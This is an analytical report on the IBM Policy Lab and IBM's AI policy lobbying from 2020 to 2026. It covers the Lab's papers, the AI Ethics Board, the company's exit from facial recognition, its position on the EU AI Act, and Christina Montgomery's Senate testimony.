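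The disclosure was less complete in practice. IBM's press release introduced the co-directors as "two long-standing experts in technology and public policy", without mentioning that they worked in GRA, IBM's government affairs office. VentureBeat and PYMNTS also left out their GRA jobs, describing Hagemann by his former think tank post and Leclerc by his trade association posts. Readers of this coverage would have known that IBM owned the Lab, but not that its directors were part of the company's advocacy team. The Lab's papers are probably best described as "openly signed lobbying". Readers should not treat them as independent research, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

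### The AI Ethics Board

IBM also has an AI Ethics Board, which uses similar terms to the Lab. The Board received its mandate in 2019, and IBM has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. It decides what IBM itself may do, whereas the Lab advised governments on what to require of companies.

IBM wrote in 2023 that trained representatives in each business unit look for ethical concerns and refer difficult ones to the Board, which reviews them and makes decisions. A sales team with a doubtful contract, for instance, would go to the Board, not the Lab. A committee of senior executives oversees the Board and helps set how much risk the company will accept. Judging by its published mission, the Lab had no comparable power over IBM's products.

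The Lab and the Board were not completely separate. Montgomery, who co-wrote the Lab's facial recognition paper, co-chairs the Board with Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics. According to IBM's *AI ethics*, the Board also sponsors work on "policy advocacy", which seems very similar to the Lab's work.

The Board also made one of the Lab's proposals easier for IBM to adopt. The AI paper proposed a lead ethics official who would be responsible for internal bodies "such as an AI Ethics Board". IBM already had such a board, so most of the work of adopting the proposal would have fallen to companies without one.

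## The Lab after its launch, 2020 to 2026

Arvind Krishna succeeded Rometty as chief executive in April 2020, less than three months after she launched the Lab at Davos. CRN's *Arvind Krishna* dates the change to January, when IBM announced it. The Lab kept both its directors, but two months into the job Krishna took a step on facial recognition that went well beyond anything in the Lab's first paper.

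### The withdrawal from facial recognition

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, Krishna wrote to members of Congress about racial justice. He offered to work with them on police reform, responsible use of technology, and wider access to skills and education, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. He also announced that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software.

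Krishna did not define "general purpose," and the phrase leaves room for a system built for one customer or one task. IBM also planned to keep supporting clients who already used its software, according to an Axios report that ASIS International cites. Some readers still took Krishna's words to mean a complete exit, as in the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Why IBM decided to halt all facial recognition development*.

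Seven months earlier, Montgomery and Hagemann had asked in the Lab's facial recognition paper, "Why ban a technology that could save time, save money, or save lives?" Krishna did not ask for a ban either, and a company can stop selling a product without wanting it banned. He also condemned mass surveillance and racial profiling in terms close to theirs. But he differed from them on policing. Montgomery and Hagemann had assumed that police would use face matching, and proposed public reports and human checks to make that acceptable. Krishna wanted a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use it, as CRN reported, which left open the possibility of a ban like the one San Francisco had already passed.

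IBM's own restriction was also broader than the one it had recommended to lawmakers. IBM had advised them in the paper to restrict particular uses and users, whereas Krishna stopped offering a whole class of software, whatever the buyer meant to do with it. Montgomery later told the Senate that IBM's AI Ethics Board had been "central" to the decision. She co-chairs the Board, so she had some reason to stress its role, but there is no evidence that the Lab took part.

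IBM still supported the paper's export proposal later in 2020, when it sent the Commerce Department recommendations for limiting exports of facial recognition systems. Padilla described the recommendations as "in line with our call last year for precision regulation", according to Ventas de Seguridad's *IBM Calls for Regulation to Control Exports of Facial Recognition Technology*. Because IBM had stopped offering such software, the limits would have mostly affected other companies.

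### The EU AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and requires some others to be disclosed. The Act clearly resembles the Lab's 2020 framework, and IBM pointed to the resemblance in its submission to the Commission (2021). IBM wrote that it had "long called for 'precision regulation'" and linked to the Lab's AI paper in a footnote.

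That submission cannot show that the Lab shaped the draft, because IBM was responding to a draft that already existed. The timing in 2020 also counts against the Lab's influence, since the leaked white paper, with its binding requirements for high-risk sectors, was circulating before Hagemann and Leclerc published. IBM's reply to the Commission's 2020 consultation on the white paper would be better evidence, as would minutes of IBM's meetings with officials. LobbyFacts lists 124 meetings between IBM and the Commission, but that number establishes only that IBM had access.

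If IBM did influence the Act, it more likely did so through the Commission's expert group on AI, which began work in 2018, before the Lab existed. IBM contributed to the group and praised the Commission for following its key recommendations on high-risk systems. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the group as dominated by industry in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) and says technology companies used it to exert influence. It makes this charge against Big Tech in general.

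The 2021 submission is more informative about what IBM thought its principles required once there was a legal text to apply them to. IBM supported the bans and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but asked for a number of changes:

- Companies that supply software tools, components or pre-trained models would not count as "providers", the Act's term for those with most of the duties.
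- The Act would not treat every AI system used in employment as high-risk.
- Regulators would lose the proposed power to request source code.
- The Commission could write its own technical specifications only after it had asked standards bodies for a standard and found the result insufficient.
- Companies would have more than 24 months to prepare.

The first request is hard to reconcile with the Lab's paper. Hagemann and Leclerc had counted suppliers of AI tools as providers, and wanted every provider to assess risks and test for bias. In 2021 IBM wanted the law not to count many of these suppliers as providers, though it accepted that they should help their customers comply. It explained that many of its products were general-purpose tools that customers trained on their own data. The Lab had said that responsibility should go to whoever could best control the harm, and IBM could argue that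 this was usually the customer. But a supermarket that buys a biased pre-trained model may be unable to find or fix the bias.

IBM had a better case on employment. The draft's wording did not clearly separate tools that rank job applicants, which are high-risk by any of the Lab's three tests, from tools that suggest training courses to staff, which probably aren't.

Other companies wanted the same relief for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) says that Big Tech pushed hard to shift compliance to "downstream deployers", and that EU governments then postponed the hardest questions about general-purpose systems in late 2022. The final Act, adopted in 2024, placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, so IBM did not get all it had asked for.

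IBM used the Lab's paper as a template when it answered a request from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority for information on algorithms. The reply repeated the paper's three pillars almost word for word. Under each pillar, it described IBM tools, such as Watson OpenScale, which monitors AI models for bias.

### Papers on data, cloud and open AI

IBM lists the Lab's work on its policy site under "Policy Lab Perspectives". The subjects go well beyond AI and include quantum computing (June 2021), climate change (January 2023), digital skills in Europe (May 2023) and the reporting of cyberattacks (September 2023).

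"Precision Regulation for Data-Driven Business Models", published on 21 November 2022, returned to the Lab's founding idea. It recommended that policymakers examine how risks differ among "consumer-facing" business models, according to the summary on IBM's policy site. As with Section 230 and Rometty's privacy law, the proposal dealt with consumer markets and so did not affect IBM's main business.

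In January 2023, *The IBM Policy Lab's 10 Recommendations for Stronger Cloud Security Policies* (Molesky and Boville, 2023) addressed governments that certify cloud services as secure enough for public bodies, through programmes such as FedRAMP in the United States and a planned European scheme. IBM competes directly in the cloud business. Mason Molesky was an IBM policy executive, and Howard Boville ran IBM's cloud platform. Neither was a co-director of the Lab.

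Many of their recommendations are technically sensible. They wanted requirements to vary with the threat and the sensitivity of the data, encryption to withstand quantum computers, and a cloud company's subcontractors to meet the same minimum standards. They also wanted certification to rely on recognised international standards, so that a company wouldn't have to prove the same thing differently in each country.

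Two of the ten had more to do with market access. Molesky and Boville opposed tests of "company ownership", which they said did not guarantee better security, and wanted customers to decide where to keep their data. If Europe reserved its highest certificate for European-owned companies, IBM could not earn it however well it protected its servers. They are right that ownership is a poor guide to the quality of encryption, but they did not address whether it affects which government can order a company to hand over data, as it may. They also favoured self-attestation and audits shared among customers over "expensive, slow, and static" audits, much as the AI paper had relied on companies to assess themselves. The paper ends by describing IBM's own cloud security products.

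On 5 December 2023 the Lab published "Why We Must Protect an Open Innovation Ecosystem for AI", which IBM lists under "Policy Lab Perspectives". The same day, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, which promotes an "open science" approach to AI. That approach set the two companies against Google and Microsoft. O'Brien (2023), reporting on the launch, wrote that technology leaders called for regulation while "lobbying hard to make sure the new rules work in their favor".

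The Alliance also adopted IBM's vocabulary. It planned educational material on the "benefits, risks, solutions, and precision regulation for AI", according to Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*. The Lab's essay was thus part of a coordinated launch, and its timing helped a campaign IBM was running with another company.

### Montgomery's Senate testimony

The most prominent use of the term came on 16 May 2023, when Montgomery testified on AI to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at the same hearing. ChatGPT had been public for less than six months, and some people wanted to regulate powerful AI models themselves, whatever their use.

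In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) called it "a serious error" to regulate AI separately from its applications, and rejected a six-month pause in development. She compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an airplane, and wrote that the rules for those products depend on their use, not on the wrench. The analogy works well for a hiring tool but less well for a model that millions of people put to uses its maker did not foresee, since a fault in the model then reaches all of them at once. Montgomery partly allowed for this by asking that developers disclose technical information about their models and the data used to train them.

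Montgomery cited the Lab's 2020 paper in a footnote and kept its proposals for a lead ethics official and testing for bias, but she went further in two ways. Hagemann and Leclerc had let companies judge their own level of risk, whereas she wanted "clear guidance" on which uses are inherently high-risk. She also said that companies should be required to carry out impact assessments for those uses and attest that they had done so. A firm selling credit-scoring software could then no longer decide for itself that the risk was low, although it would still carry out its own assessment.

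On 5 June, Montgomery (2023) answered senators' written follow-up questions in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, giving a longer list that included three items missing from her testimony. IBM wanted a way to identify harms to consumers that regulators' existing powers could not remedy. It also wanted federal law to override state laws on similar concerns. Finally, it wanted the new AI rules enforced by agencies "rather than through a private right of action", meaning that individuals could not sue under them. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool, for example, could only complain to an agency or sue under existing discrimination law.

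Altman had called for a new liability framework. Montgomery disagreed and wrote that the existing common law could settle most questions. She didn't repeat the Lab's 2020 proposal for a safe harbour for companies that adopt standards. She also opposed extending Section 230's protection to AI, which was consistent with Hagemann's July 2019 post.

### IBM's AI policy since 2024

By 2024 the EU had its AI Act, and IBM turned to how the law would work in practice. IBM's *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (2024), a policy agenda for Europe, asked the EU to concentrate on existing rules before adding more, and to treat business and consumer markets differently. It called for AI companies to be "closely associated" with the drafting of codes and guidance. Padilla had predicted in 2020 that compliance could become a selling point, and the 2024 paper advertised watsonx.governance, IBM software that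 helps organisations prepare for AI regulation.

In the United States, IBM's position moved further from the 2020 paper. In October 2025 Krishna told Axios that he wanted federal legislation and was sorry Senator Ted Cruz had failed to get a moratorium on state AI laws through Congress. Asked which rules the federal government should impose, he named none and pointed to existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection, according to Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*. Montgomery had also wanted federal law to replace state laws, but she had listed what the federal law should contain. A moratorium alone would have removed state rules without replacing them with the Lab's five demands or any others.

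Krishna was answering briefly in an edited interview, so his silence on those demands doesn't prove that IBM had dropped them. On its *Government and Regulatory Affairs* page, still online in August 2026, IBM supports transparency in algorithmic decisions, regular audits of algorithms and public reporting on their effects. Public reporting goes beyond what Hagemann and Leclerc had asked of most companies. Still, Krishna's answer was much closer to the White House draft of January 2020 than to the Lab's paper of the same month.

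The White House released a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on 20 March 2026, a blueprint for legislation on subjects from child safety to energy. Three days later, IBM welcomed it in its *Rapid Response news* as a significant and important step. In June, IBM returned to Europe's wish for technological independence in the same series, writing that control "must be built into the architecture". Molesky and Boville had similarly argued for technical safeguards over ownership rules three years earlier.

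### The directors and the heads of GRA

Hagemann's latest confirmed post is from 2024, when BBB National Programs listed him as a speaker. He was then both co-director of the Lab and IBM's Global AI Policy Issue Lead, so he had moved from general technology policy to leading the company's work on AI policy.

Leclerc became IBM's director of EU affairs. He was vice-chair of an AmCham EU committee when the Lab launched, and in March 2025 AmCham EU elected him a vice-chair of its board for two years (AmCham EU, 2025). He succeeded a representative of ExxonMobil. The election announcement is the latest dated confirmation that he worked at IBM.

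Padilla has left IBM and is a senior advisor at Brunswick Group, where he advises companies on trade, technology and tax policy. Mike Harney now leads GRA. Like Padilla, he had worked at the Commerce Department, where he was chief of staff from 2021 to 2023 and helped carry out the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chipmaking. Before joining IBM, he ran public affairs at CLEAR, a company that verifies identities with biometrics, according to The Conference Board's *Mike Harney*.

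No IBM announcement of the handover from Padilla to Harney has surfaced. Harney cannot have joined before 2023, and he held the post by December 2025. IBM's policy site still named Padilla as head of GRA when it carried an item from May 2024. The change therefore probably came between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, unless the site was already out of date.

### Whether the Lab still operates

The latest known Lab publication is the December 2023 essay on open AI. In September 2025 the Lab's page on IBM's website still named Hagemann and Leclerc as co-directors. There is no known closure notice, new name or Lab paper from 2025 or 2026.

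IBM's web pages are poor evidence either way, because the company leaves old text online. The GRA page that was live in August 2026 refers to "last year, in 2023", so it evidently dates from 2024. It lists Leclerc but mentions neither Hagemann nor the Lab. That omission proves little, because the page doesn't name Padilla or Harney either. The Lab's own page is undated and could be just as old.

The labels IBM gave its publications are slightly better evidence. It published a post on complying with the AI Act in May 2024 and its European agenda that September. Both were clearly within the Lab's field, but neither carried the Lab's name. However, IBM had labelled its posts inconsistently even when the Lab was active. On 26 September 2023, it filed a post on cyber incident reporting under the Lab and one on NIST's framework for AI risk under general policy positions.

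The Lab's status in December 2026 is therefore unconfirmed. If it was mainly a name for some of GRA's work, IBM could have stopped using the name without closing an office or announcing the change, and Leclerc's job in Brussels would have changed very little.
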